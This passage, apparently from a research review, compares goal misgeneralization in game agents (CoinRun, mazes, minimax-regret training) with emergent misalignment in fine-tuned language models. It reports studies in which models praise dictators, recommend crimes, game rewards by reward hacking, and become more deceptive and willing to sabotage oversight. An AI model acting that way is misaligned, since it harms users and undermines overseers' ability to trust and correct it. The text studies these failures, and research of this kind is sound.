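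A possible explanation is that these levels penalize one proxy but not another. An agent that goes to the exact corner fails in most of them, but one that heads for the corner and takes the cheese when it is close succeeds in nearly all of them. The second agent does badly only when the cheese is far from the corner, which never happens when the cheese is confined to a small region around it.

The same kind of rule does much less harm in CoinRun. An agent that runs right and takes the coin when it is close will pass near almost every coin, since it crosses the whole level anyway. This may be why the last 20 percent was enough. It also means a high score in that test does not prove the agent gave up the goal of reaching the end. To find out, one would have to start the agent in the middle of a level with the coin behind it.

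### How rare is too rare?

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues developed a theory of this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They classify levels by comparing an intended goal with a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level cannot make an agent abandon the proxy, because an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns full reward.

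In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal. If the shortfall is more than C, the level is C-distinguishing. Total reward in the theory ranges from 0 to 1, so at C = 0.8 the policy loses more than 80 percent of the maximum.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, where the agent is used. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun and maze experiments, α was exactly 0.

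Ordinary training never finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within a small tolerance ε of the maximum. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC there.

The proof constructs the policy. In every level it does what is best for the proxy, and in the distinguishing levels it does so in a way that costs more than C. In training it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so

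$$\text{average loss in training} \;\le\; \alpha \cdot 1 \;\le\; \varepsilon, \qquad \text{average loss in deployment} \;>\; \beta C.$$

Suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8. The policy loses between 0.008 and 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. In deployment, where every level is distinguishing, it loses more than 0.8.

This policy loses more than C on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is more than αC, and it falls outside the tolerance once αC reaches ε. In the example, this happens at α = 0.02/0.8, or 2.5 percent. A policy that lost only 0.4 on each distinguishing level could stay within the tolerance until α reached 5 percent. The failure should therefore fade as distinguishing levels become more common, starting with the policies that lose the most on them.

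The theorem shows only that a bad policy can count as nearly optimal, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of it. No one knows ε in advance, so designers cannot use the theorem to determine how many distinguishing levels to include.

### Training for the worst level

An average can hide a large loss in a few levels. The alternative is to judge a policy by the level in which its regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward, is largest. Its regret in a level θ is

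$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where V is expected total reward. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\; G(\pi;\theta).$$

This is like a contest between the agent and an adversary, a program that chooses the levels. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary gives it levels with the cheese outside the corner until it stops ignoring it, so it no longer matters how rare such levels are in the original training mix.

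The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. If policies can see the whole level, a single policy could play every level perfectly, so the best possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore also on average over any mix. In the example, the tolerance is 0.02, so any policy that training could accept would lose at most 0.02 in deployment. The proxy policy is far outside this tolerance, with a worst-case regret of more than 0.8.

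The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose two CoinRun levels look identical at the start, but the upper path leads to the coin in one and the lower path in the other. No policy can make the best choice in both, so some regret is unavoidable. The adversary may then concentrate on such pairs, and the objective does not reward reducing regret on other levels below this unavoidable amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this to their bound and suggest that a refined version of the objective could address the problem.

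An adversary that picks the levels where the agent scores lowest will tend to pick unsolvable ones, such as levels where walls cut the cheese off completely, because every agent scores zero there. An adversary that seeks regret avoids these levels, because nobody could have done better and so regret is zero. When the researchers made their adversaries seek low scores, around 80 percent of the stored levels in one maze game were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary training levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents also did not learn to play ordinary levels well.

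### Tests in three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three games in which a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid. The first and third games closely resemble the earlier maze and keys-and-chests experiments. The second replaces the choice between colour and shape with a choice between a piece of cheese and a dish. Only the cheese earns reward, but the agent's input shows the dish in six separate grids of numbers, which makes the dish easier to learn from.

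They mixed distinguishing levels into training at shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with none and with nothing else. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. The plain method, domain randomization, simply draws new levels from the training mix throughout. The last column shows roughly how large a share of distinguishing levels it needed:

| World | Ordinary training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed by domain randomization |
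|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese at a random place | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did badly on the distinguishing levels but still scored well on ordinary ones. In the two cheese worlds, they also reliably reached the corner or the dish, as one would expect if they had learned the wrong goal rather than lacked skill. In keys-and-chests, the researchers recorded how many keys the agent carried. An agent can use at most three keys in a level with three chests, so carrying more is direct evidence of excessive collecting. The original keys-and-chests experiment did not measure this.

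The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these worlds. The thresholds also depend on how the game is encoded as input to the network. Even domain randomization became fairly robust at small shares when the dish appeared in one grid instead of six, and it became much more vulnerable with more grids, although the levels and the reward had not changed. So no percentage is safe in general, and the figures in the table are best read as applying only to these three games.

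Longer training helped a little. In the dish world, when 1 in 1,000 levels were distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the optimum and so reduce ε. But when distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not make domain randomization as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

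### Searching for levels with high regret

No practical method can check the agent's regret on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that keep a store of 4,096 levels, meant to be the ones on which the agent currently has the most regret.

The simpler method is a form of prioritized level replay (PLR). It alternates between two steps. In the first, it draws new levels from the training mix, lets the agent play them, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest estimates. In the second, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. As the agent learns to handle a level, its regret on that level falls, and other levels replace it in the store.

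ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step. It copies the levels it has just used for training, edits the copies, for example by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps those on which the agent also has high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but once the store contained a level with the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could make many more like it.

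With the published settings, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million new levels. At the smallest share tested, only around 16 of these would be distinguishing levels. Domain randomization does not return to these levels after the agent has trained on them, whereas ACCEL can copy and vary them as long as the agent's regret on them stays high.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level, and the researchers tried two. The practical one is the highest reward the agent has ever achieved in that level. The other comes from an oracle, a program that calculates the exact answer from the layout. For keys-and-chests, the oracle checks 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects, which is feasible only because the game is so small.

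With a 1 percent share of distinguishing levels, every regret-based method avoided the failure in the world with cheese in the corner, while domain randomization needed a share of about 10 percent. Some methods stayed robust at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle did best, staying robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust regret-based method overall.

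The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also play levels without training on them. But the extra computing time does not explain their advantage, because domain randomization still did worse in the dish world after training for seven and a half times as many steps.

For each method and mix in the corner world, the researchers tested one agent on 122 copies of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents that were robust on average still failed to get the cheese when it was in particular positions. An average over random levels can easily hide this kind of weakness.

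In a variation similar to the region experiment, even the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a square around the corner. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods increased the share of distinguishing levels in training, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

### Why ACCEL failed in keys-and-chests

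In keys-and-chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than plain domain randomization. The problem was the estimate of the best possible reward, which relies on the agent's best result so far. If the agent has always played a level badly, this estimate is too low, so the level's regret appears small.

Consider an example with invented numbers that ignores the discount for later rewards. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, suppose the agent spends so long collecting keys that it always opens exactly two chests. Its best and average results are both 2, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, suppose it opens 2.5 chests on average and three at best. Its estimated regret there is 0.5, which matches its true regret. The method therefore keeps the second level and discards the first, the one that would have corrected the agent's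 goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give much the same explanation. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to do well there by luck. They think the mistaken estimates harmed ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL has more freedom to create levels. ACCEL worked well when it used the oracle's correct figures.

This failure matters beyond one game because it is most likely when an agent pursues the wrong goal most consistently. Only an agent that sometimes reaches the cheese by chance leaves evidence that more reward was available. The researchers suggest estimating how much reward a level offers with a separately trained network or with the critic. But the critic's predictions could share the agent's mistake, since in CoinRun it assigned a high value to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible.

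### Supplying information in other ways

Some methods try to identify the right goal without any reward from levels where the possible goals differ. Armstrong and colleagues took this approach in CoinRun with "concept extrapolation", which extends an agent's learned concepts to new situations. Their algorithm, ACE, searches for reward functions that fit the training data equally well but assign different rewards on new data.

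The agent first trained on standard levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidates for the true reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could look at one typical image for each candidate and choose between them. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate in place of the real reward.

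This agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of the test levels, compared with about 59 percent for the standard agent. A version without the human choice, which pursued the average of the two candidates, got it in 65.42 percent. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, because an agent that had only become better at running right would not be expected to turn around.

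The size of the improvement is harder to judge. ACE's own developers ran the test, and the comparison agent had no extra practice in the new kind of level. Armstrong and colleagues also don't report how many coins an agent trained with the true reward would have collected, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28 percent comes from a wrong goal and how much from ordinary deaths and dead ends.

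The main requirement is a sample of the new levels before the agent has to perform in them. The designers don't need to write a reward for these levels, but someone has to recognize the right goal when shown a picture of it. Exploring also carried no risk here, because a CoinRun character that dies starts again.

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues describe one way to decide when it should ask, which is to train many models that all fit the training data and let a human decide whenever the models disagree. They note that the agent will ask far too often if every model has to agree before it may act. They also warn that if the models' votes are weighted by plausibility, the outcome depends heavily on the initial judgement of how plausible each model is.

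In the CoinRun experiments, agents trained from different random seeds consistently learned to run right. A group of such agents would probably agree on running past the coin, and so would never ask. The agents need to have learned different goals, and varying the random seed alone may not ensure this. ACE addresses this by searching for candidates that disagree.

*Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from a Mentor* (Trinh and colleagues, 2024) studies ways for an agent to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for the best action, with a penalty for asking. This would not require training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, but it does require an expert who is available during deployment and knows the right action, and a detector that reacts before the agent does harm. The agent's certainty about its next move may be a poor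 signal, since an agent can be quite certain while running past a coin it was meant to collect.

A written description of the task might also help an agent learn the intended goal. *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), a master's thesis by Giulio Starace, explores using such descriptions to shift the agent's inductive bias towards that goal. This mainly requires the agent to understand the description, and an agent trained from scratch could misgeneralize the description too. If the instruction "get the coin" appears only in levels where the coin is at the end, the agent could just as well learn that these words mean "run right". A pretrained language model could supply the usual meaning, but then the system would no longer have learned only from the game.

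### Can someone supply the right levels and reward?

Training on distinguishing levels works only if someone can produce them and reward them correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions. The main advantage of regret-based training is that nobody has to know the proxy goal or identify the distinguishing levels in advance. If a simulator can produce a wide range of situations, the adversary can find those levels.

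But this approach can only find levels that the simulator can produce. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR had none to select and ACCEL had none to copy. A version of ACCEL with freer edits succeeded even then, because its edits could move the cheese to any square or change whether keys or chests were scarce. By writing those edits, the researchers had supplied the variation that the training mix lacked.

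In a small game, this requirement is easy to meet. A designer who routinely randomized the position of every object, as the standard Procgen maze does with its cheese, would have avoided the CoinRun failure without thinking about goals.

Outside games, the list of conditions to vary in training has no obvious end. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking restaurants when she would prefer a video call. Its training did not include a pandemic, or countless other conditions such as a major world war. Designers can hardly include them all, and nobody would have thought of many of them beforehand.

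Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that regret-based training will improve as AI systems do, because more capable systems should be better at finding or creating the rare situations in which an agent goes wrong. Their experiments partly support this, because the more flexible search usually worked better. But it failed in keys-and-chests when the regret estimates were poor, so a stronger search is useful only if those estimates are reliable.

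Regret depends on the reward. In CoinRun, the reward is defined wherever the coin is placed. In the maze with the yellow line, however, the reward doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem should count. Until someone decides, the regret of choosing either one is undefined, so no adversary can correct the agent's choice.

A reward can also be right in common situations but wrong in rare ones, and regret-based training could make such an error worse. Suppose a bug in the game gave points for touching a wall in one unusual kind of level. An agent that ignored the wall would seem to have high regret there, so the adversary would show it more of these levels until it learned to touch the wall. In ordinary training, these levels would appear too rarely for the error to matter much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in such rare cases. They suggest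 that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour despite that uncertainty.

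## How does this differ from the broad shifts of fine-tuned language models?

In CoinRun, training rewarded only the right behaviour, whereas emergent misalignment begins with training that teaches the wrong behaviour in one narrow subject. When researchers fine-tune a well-behaved language model on insecure code or bad medical advice, it can start to behave badly on subjects the training data didn't cover.

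Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that contains security holes. When they then asked the model about topics unrelated to code, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives their figures as 20 percent misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48. Betley's team fixed the set of 48 in advance, so the lower figure better indicates how often the model gave misaligned answers.

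As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on nearly the same code, but in these examples the user requested it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. What the examples imply about the assistant's reasons for writing the code seems to matter.

The usual scoring method for fine-tuned models separates misaligned answers from incoherent ones, a distinction much like the one between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

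A model fine-tuned on insecure code writes insecure code, as anyone would expect. The surprise is that the bad behaviour spreads so far.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same subjects did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

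The strength of the effect depends on details that have little to do with how bad the data is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that switching the format of the training data between requests for advice and coding tasks, without changing the content, significantly reduced misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. For example, misaligned models had seemed to recover very quickly when retrained on good data, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the team controlled for answer length.

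Results also differ between models. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which the effect largely failed to appear across open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in all four open-weight models they tried. Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to the eight selected questions were misaligned.

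### The persona explanation

According to the leading explanation, a language model learns in pretraining to represent what kind of person is writing, because this helps it predict text by many different people. A persona is a pattern inside the model that represents such a character. Someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about other things too, so fine-tuning on such advice may strengthen a persona that affects the model's answers on every subject.

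Nadaf calls this the inference account, because the training data acts as evidence about the author. Bayes' rule shows how such evidence would add up. For a set of examples D = {x₁, x₂, …},

$$\frac{P(\text{bad author}\mid D)}{P(\text{good author}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{bad author})}{P(\text{good author})}\;\prod_i \frac{P(x_i\mid \text{bad author})}{P(x_i\mid \text{good author})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one author in 100 is bad, and that bad authors answer a coding request with insecure code 90 percent of the time and good authors 10 percent of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds that the author is bad by nine. Three of them raise the odds from 1:99 to 729:99, a probability of about 88 percent. If the request is for a security course, good and bad authors are equally likely to supply insecure code, so the probability stays at 1 percent however many insecure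 answers there are.

Fine-tuning does not perform this calculation explicitly, but the example shows why the same code could have different effects in the two versions of the experiment. It also shows why the explanation does not apply to CoinRun, where the network has never learned to represent authors.

Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million of them. Using 44 questions, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened each one to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

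The most powerful of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those examined.

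Several of the other features represent sarcasm or satire, so the fine-tuned models do not just switch to a single evil character. Their bad behaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

### Removing a persona before it can spread

Wang and colleagues found their features by examining models that were already misaligned. This leaves open whether the features cause the broad change or only accompany it, although the steering experiments suggest that they cause it. Nadaf addressed this by looking for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, before any fine-tuning.

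Nadaf had the model write an answer, then fed the answer back to it twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Since the words were identical, any difference in the model's activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for many answers in each of four subjects and extracted the four directions that captured most of the difference. These directions span a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

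The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 51.3 percent on average. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by an average of 4/5120, or about 0.08 percent. The model therefore seems to represent recklessness in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport.

Nadaf then tested whether this subspace matters for emergent misalignment, with two operations on the activations h:

$$h' = h - UU^{\mathsf T}h \;\;\text{(removal)}, \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v \;\;\text{(injection)}.$$

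The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so removal deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace. Injection adds a multiple α of a vector v from the subspace.

After ordinary fine-tuning on narrow bad data, 27.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning, this fell to 0.0 percent, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Injecting the subspace into the original model, which had not been trained on the bad data, produced 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent misaligned answers as the strength of the injection increased. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

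This is the strongest evidence for the persona explanation so far, because the subspace existed before the bad training and the interventions worked in both directions. But removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The rate at which the model followed its bad training data fell from about 90 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to zero with the subspace removed. If the model could not learn to give bad advice in one subject, that behaviour could not spread to others. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether removing the subspace took away the cause of broad misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

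Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36 percent of the misalignment. So the subspace may be necessary for the bad behaviour to form but not be the only way the model later expresses it.

Another problem for the persona explanation is that it relies heavily on the security-course control, and the model in Nadaf's own runs did not clearly reproduce that result. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after fine-tuning on the educational version. If anything, this is the reverse of the original result. A more sensitive measure, based on how the first training step changes the probabilities of prewritten answers, did show the expected order, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the shift that both versions shared.

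All of these results come from one model, and they don't show where the subspace came from. Nadaf extracted it after the model had been trained as an assistant, and that training could have created or sharpened the subspace. Nadaf suggests repeating the extraction on the version of the model that had only been pretrained.

### Where the personas might come from

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace persona features back to pretraining text. They used Wang and colleagues' method on their four models and found that bad fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features related to refusing requests and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in one model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, a far higher share than after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features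 they selected caused any misalignment when strengthened, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the important features. The documents came from an open collection that stands in for the models' pretraining data, which the developers have not published. The search turned up recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power, much as the persona explanation would predict.

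However, fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that either the format of a response or the phrasing typical of language models must play an important role.

An experiment with human-written answers helps to separate these two possibilities. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public archive. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Machine-written phrasing is therefore not necessary, so the format of a response is the more likely explanation. This would fit the persona account, because a bad answer is evidence about whoever gave it, while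 a story about a villain reveals little about its author. But the account does not explain why the upvoted answers, which should have been evidence of a good author, also caused misalignment.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral views as each of 100 personas. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. The fine-tuned models also answered less consistently when asked the same question again as the same persona, although most of this loss occurred with secure code too.

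If Costa and Vicente are right, some of a misaligned model's bad answers may come from a cruder representation of characters in general, and not only from a switch from a helpful character to a villainous one.

### Breadth as a by-product of optimization

The rival explanation, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, is that broad misalignment could be a side effect of changing the network's weights, with no author involved. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way improves performance on the training data, and many of the same weights also affect the network's behaviour on other subjects.

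The two accounts predict different results when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. If the data is evidence about an author, consistent bad advice in four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount in one. If the broad shift is only a side effect of separate weight changes, combining subjects should add nothing beyond their separate effects.

Nadaf measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on a mixture of four subjects raised it by 128.2, while adding together the weight changes from four separate trainings raised it by 115.6. This difference supports the persona account, but a mixture of harmless data also raised the log-probability by 115.2, so about nine tenths of the mixture's increase had nothing to do with the data being bad. When a judge model rated the answers, the four-subject mixture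 did not produce reliably more misaligned answers than single subjects did.

A first training step on ordinary harmless conversation moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more directly than a first step on insecure code did. Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning uses an existing persona on top of a much larger general drift, which the persona account does not explain.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) address a related question in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

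This is closely related to goal misgeneralization. Suppose the training data consists only of medical questions with bad answers. A model could learn to give bad advice only when the question is about medicine, or to give bad advice whatever the question. Both solutions fit the data equally well because it contains no other questions, so inductive bias decides between them, as it does between reaching the coin and running right. The narrow solution requires the model to recognize medical questions and treat them differently, which may be why training finds the general solution more easily, even though the general solution changes the model's behaviour on far more questions.

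Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to make training produce a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, rose and fell during training. No schedule produced a model that learned the financial advice as well but was meaningfully better aligned on other questions. This is a fairly weak test, since changing the learning rate is only one of many ways to influence which solution results from training.

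The two explanations are compatible. A general solution might be easy to reach because pretraining has already built the persona it requires. Fine-tuning would then only need to strengthen that persona, but it would have to construct the narrow solution. On this view, inductive bias matters for both the CoinRun agent and the language model, but pretraining has changed which solutions are simple for the language model.

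### When reward does the teaching

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, the model learns by copying example answers. These answers give the model much more information than the single number a game agent receives as a reward, so they might contain traces of a misaligned author that a reward would not.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. The models never saw a bad example to imitate, but those rewarded for inaccurate answers became broadly misaligned. In some of these models, the written reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

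They also trained a version of o3-mini that had never received safety training, and it became more misaligned than the ordinary version. So the broad change can't be only a loss of what safety training had added. In the experiments that used example answers, safety training made little difference.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a case closer to the game experiments. They studied reward hacking by a pretrained model during the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for their products. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowingly Wrong* that broad misalignment followed. The model had found a way to score well without doing the task properly, and nobody had written a grader to reward harmful advice.

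Reward hacking had a somewhat different result in Wang and colleagues' preliminary study. Their model learned to cheat on real coding problems but scored 0 percent on their main test of misalignment. That test counts only malicious intent towards people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The model did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active. Whether a model that cheats counts as broadly misaligned may therefore depend partly on which bad behaviours the test includes.

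### A comparison that changes two things

CoinRun and emergent misalignment differ both in whether the network was pretrained and in what the training signal favoured. Separating these two differences gives four cases:

| | Signal is correct but fits more than one goal | Signal endorses bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | The CoastRunners boat circles for points |
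| Pretrained | Gopher asks "What's 6?" | A language model fine-tuned on insecure code praises dictators |

In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same few targets whenever they reappeared. This is specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization, because the game rewarded this behavior.

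Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples of how to evaluate simple expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model in the examples asked the user for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied.

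Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. All ten examples fit both this goal and the intended one, which is to ask only when necessary. The case is slightly less ambiguous than CoinRun, however, because the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher's pretraining must have included a lot of arithmetic, but this did not prevent the mistake.

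The CoinRun agent and a language model fine-tuned on insecure code differ both in whether they were pretrained and in whether their training data contained bad behaviour. If the language model's failure spreads further, either difference or the combination of the two could be the cause, and we can't determine which from this comparison.

Comparing within a column is better in principle because it keeps the kind of signal the same, but the CoinRun agent and Gopher differ in almost everything else. The CoinRun agent learned from reward over a long training run, whereas Gopher saw ten examples in a prompt and its weights did not change. The experiment also tested Gopher only on arithmetic, so it can't show whether correct but ambiguous training would have affected the model's behaviour on other subjects.

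The closest match for the CoastRunners agent in the right-hand column is the reward-hacking model of MacDiarmid and colleagues, since both learned by reinforcement learning to exploit a flawed reward. Only the language model had been pretrained, and it became broadly misaligned. This suggests that pretraining may contribute to broad misalignment, but the comparison is limited because the CoastRunners agent could only output steering commands and so had no way to show misalignment in other areas, such as by praising a dictator.

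The boundary between the table's columns is also less clear than it looks. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong but harmless answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. When the arithmetic answers were slightly wrong, 4 percent of the model's responses to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they were the most absurdly wrong, more than 60 percent were. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became.

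After this training, the model gave wrong answers when asked openly but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. They tested the idea on 12 facts by teaching the model a false version of each in two ways. In the first, they instructed the model to assert the false version. In the second, they trained it on data describing a world in which that version was true, which led the model to believe it more deeply. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

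These results suggest that pretraining may give a model beliefs as well as a collection of personas, and later training can contradict those beliefs. A CoinRun agent starts with no beliefs about coins, so no reward could require it to act against any.

### Experiments that vary the pretraining

To isolate the effect of pretraining, an experiment would have to give the same narrow training to networks that differ only in what they learned beforehand. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes close by comparing four language models with different pretraining data. One was pretrained on a filtered collection and another on a collection with extra text about well-behaved AI, and these two had the lowest rates of misalignment before any harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, all four models became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently did better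 than the others.

This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave mainly because they have read about misbehaving AI. It is much weaker evidence against the persona explanation in general, because the study was about text that discusses AI, and removing that text still leaves plenty of human villains for a model to learn from.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* and used no human text. They pretrained GPT-2-small, a small language-model design, from random weights on an artificial language with no meaning. The network still counts as pretrained because it learned many tasks before the narrow fine-tuning, but the researchers controlled all of its training data.

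This language is made up of units called steps. Each step appears as a short string of symbols that varies between occurrences, much as people can express one idea in different words. A domain determines which steps occur and which can follow which, much like a subject such as medicine. A task determines which steps the answer should contain. Every task has two valid answers, variant 1 and variant 2. In one task, for instance, variant 1 is the last step of the input and variant 2 is the first. Askin and colleagues call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned, although neither is better.

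The network first trained on all domains and tasks, with both variants present. It then trained for 3,000 steps on variant 1 alone, again across all domains and tasks, as a counterpart to safety training. Finally, it trained on variant 2 for ten steps of 16 examples each, in one task in one domain.

In one case, the final stage used a task about which steps in the input are repeated. Afterwards, the network gave variant 2 in 84 to 93 percent of its answers to that task in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. The change also spread to some other tasks:

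| Task | Increase in variant 2, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Repeated or unrepeated step (the task it trained on) | 84 to 93 |
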